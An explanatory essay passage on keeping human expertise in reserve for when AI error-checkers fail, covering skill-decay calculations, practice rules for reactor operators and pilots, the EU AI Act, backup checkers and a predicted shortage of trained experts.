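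Gan and Gan simulated these results using numbers they chose for illustration, and nobody has measured such a drop in a real organisation. In the simulation, the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, which few companies would tolerate. Gan and Gan also assume that somebody notices the failure. A checker might instead keep running but miss a new kind of error, and then no one would start retraining. The model also leaves out over-reliance, so people who tend to follow the AI would probably catch fewer errors than the table shows, even while the checker is working.

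Over a long run that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. That could make it worse off overall if errors are more common or more harmful during a failure, for example if a software update disables the checker and also introduces bugs, or if an attacker waits for the checker to fail.

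Requiring the organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors during any failure would add about 15% to its combined cost of errors and upkeep. Organisations also keep less skill when other people bear the harm. An organisation that has the middle checker and pays for only 30% of the damage would catch 23% of errors at the first failure, instead of 50%.

### Measuring a reserve and making it last

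An organisation can measure how much ability its staff still have by testing them with the AI switched off. Suppose it gives them 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and they flag 50 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones. Since $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.05)$ is −1.645, their $d'$ is 1.645 and its square is 2.71. Subtracting 0.25, the squared $d'$ that untrained people would have, leaves a skill of 2.46. To flag 90 of the wrong answers and still only 5 of the right ones, they would need a skill of 8.31, more than three times as much.

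A test of this size can easily distinguish those two levels, but it is too small to detect the decline over a single period. If natural errors are rare, testers can plant known errors in work they have otherwise verified, though this only measures whether people catch the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant.

Passing the test once isn't enough if people's skill fades faster than the organisation can retrain them. Suppose the staff need a skill of 1 (in any unit) to meet a target, and they lose 10% of it each period. The AI checker fails, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If they start at exactly 1, they meet the target at first, then fall to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at 1 or above throughout, they have to start with

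$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372$$

From there they fall to 1.235, 1.111 and then 1. If training took ten periods instead of four, they would have to start at about 2.58. The organisation can hold less if people already in training will finish in time, or if doing the checking by hand during the failure restores the staff's skill.

### Rules that require practice

Some regulators already make people practise skills they might otherwise lose through automation. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who keep an active licence only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who works fewer must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary.

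The rule for American airline pilots is lighter, requiring at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This may do little for the skills that were weakest among Casner's pilots, because a pilot can land a plane three times with the navigation computer on. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to tell how often they did.

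The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is less specific about practice. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage if part of the AI failed. An organisation could appoint well-qualified people and still end up like the one in the bottom row of the table.

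STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission to come with a video in which an author explains the work, though authors may still use AI to produce it. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Explaining a proof can expose a fault, as it did for the student who fell silent for 30 seconds and then changed her mind. But authors can rehearse a video, and explaining their own result doesn't show that they could find the mistake in somebody else's.

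### Backups that don't depend on people

Gan and Gan acknowledge that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it could instead keep a second AI checker, delay its decisions, suspend the service, or bring in outside experts.

By the model's formula, a spare AI could be more useful than well-practised staff. Suppose the organisation with the best checker also has a spare as good as the middle one ($G = 6.25$). If the spare keeps working when the main checker fails, and the staff have independent evidence, the spare and the staff would together catch 84% of errors, compared with 21.5% for those staff alone and 75.0% for the fully practised staff in the top row.

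The spare has to fail at different times from the main checker, though, and miss different errors. If both run on the same company's servers, one outage can stop both. Different AI models also make many of the same mistakes, so the spare may miss the same kinds of error that the main checker can't recognise.

Waiting for a repair works well when the delay does little harm. If the AI that checks a lender's loan quotes stops working, the lender can send the quotes a day late. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive, but a plane in the air can't shut down. Some reactor faults develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to diagnose. Bainbridge thought those needed a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers couldn't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. People who can still do the checking themselves are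 therefore most useful in emergencies that can't wait for a repair but leave enough time to think.

An organisation can also ask its staff to flag answers more readily during a failure. In the simulation, letting the false alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% increases detection by the least practised staff from 21.5% to 50.6%. Somebody then has to handle four times as many false alarms, so this suits a short failure better than a long one.

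None of these backups starts unless someone knows that the main checker has failed. Organisations can detect a failure by regularly testing the checker on new cases with known answers, though for open-ended questions they usually need experts to supply those answers.

### Whether a few experts are enough

When a question has a bounded check, a few experts can write the tests and calculators that millions of other people use.

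A few experts are less help when each case needs its own judgement. A small group of advisers couldn't advise every borrower on whether to take out a loan. There might also be too few experts in an emergency. Suppose a group of hospitals uses AI to check 10,000 scans a week and has enough practised doctors to read 500. If the AI fails, those doctors can read only 5% of the scans, and the other patients have to wait or have their scans read by someone out of practice.

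There can also be enough checkers overall but too few of the right kind. Gan and Gan report that between 2024 and 2025, the list of reviewers for ICLR, a large AI conference, more than doubled, while submissions rose by about 60%. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32%, so each handled an average of 14.1 papers, up from 11.6. Writing a review and settling a disagreement between reviewers are different skills, so extra reviewers don't make up for a shortage of area chairs.

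### Where the next experts come from

Bainbridge noticed that the people watching automated plants in the early 1980s had once controlled them by hand. She wrote that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators wouldn't have. Trained professionals who check AI now are in a similar position, and students who let AI do their work have often learned less.

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that employers have little reason to preserve human expertise themselves. A firm that replaces its juniors with AI keeps all the savings and can later hire experienced people whom other firms trained. If every firm does this, there will eventually be no experienced people to hire. Firms used to train juniors mainly because they needed somebody to do the simpler work, and new experts were a side effect. Lovett expects the shortage to take years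 to appear. If firms had stopped hiring juniors in 2023, they could still have hired people trained earlier, and the shortage would appear between about 2030 and 2045.

Some employment figures fit this account. Lovett cites a study of American payroll data by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms between October 2022 and September 2025, while employment of those aged 35 to 49 grew by more than 8%. But Lovett also cites Danish research that found no effect of AI on workers' earnings or hours in its first two years of use. Neither study measured expertise, and Lovett presents the shortage as a prediction that hasn't yet come true.

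The retraining formula gives a rough estimate of how large a shortage could be. Suppose a profession stops training juniors, loses 3% of its experts to retirement each year, and needs 15 years to train a new expert. To have enough experts until the first replacements are ready, it has to start with about 1.53 times as many as it needs. A profession with no surplus would be about a third short by then.

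Organisations could keep training people without giving them all the old junior work. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which deliberate practice on simulators taught specific skills better than ordinary clinical training. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge thought training for such faults should teach general problem-solving strategies. Lovett expects professions such as medicine to lose expertise more slowly than software or financial analysis, because these professions require supervised practice before people can work alone. In less regulated fields, a professional body or government might have to divide the cost of training among the firms that benefit.

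Lovett assumes that AI will keep needing expert oversight, and says the problem would be different if AI became reliable enough to work alone. AI is improving so fast that some of the expertise that takes 15 years to build may be unnecessary by the time people have it. But a profession can stop training juniors in a year and would need well over a decade to reverse that. This is a good reason to keep training some people for work where errors do serious harm, even if many of them turn out not to be needed.
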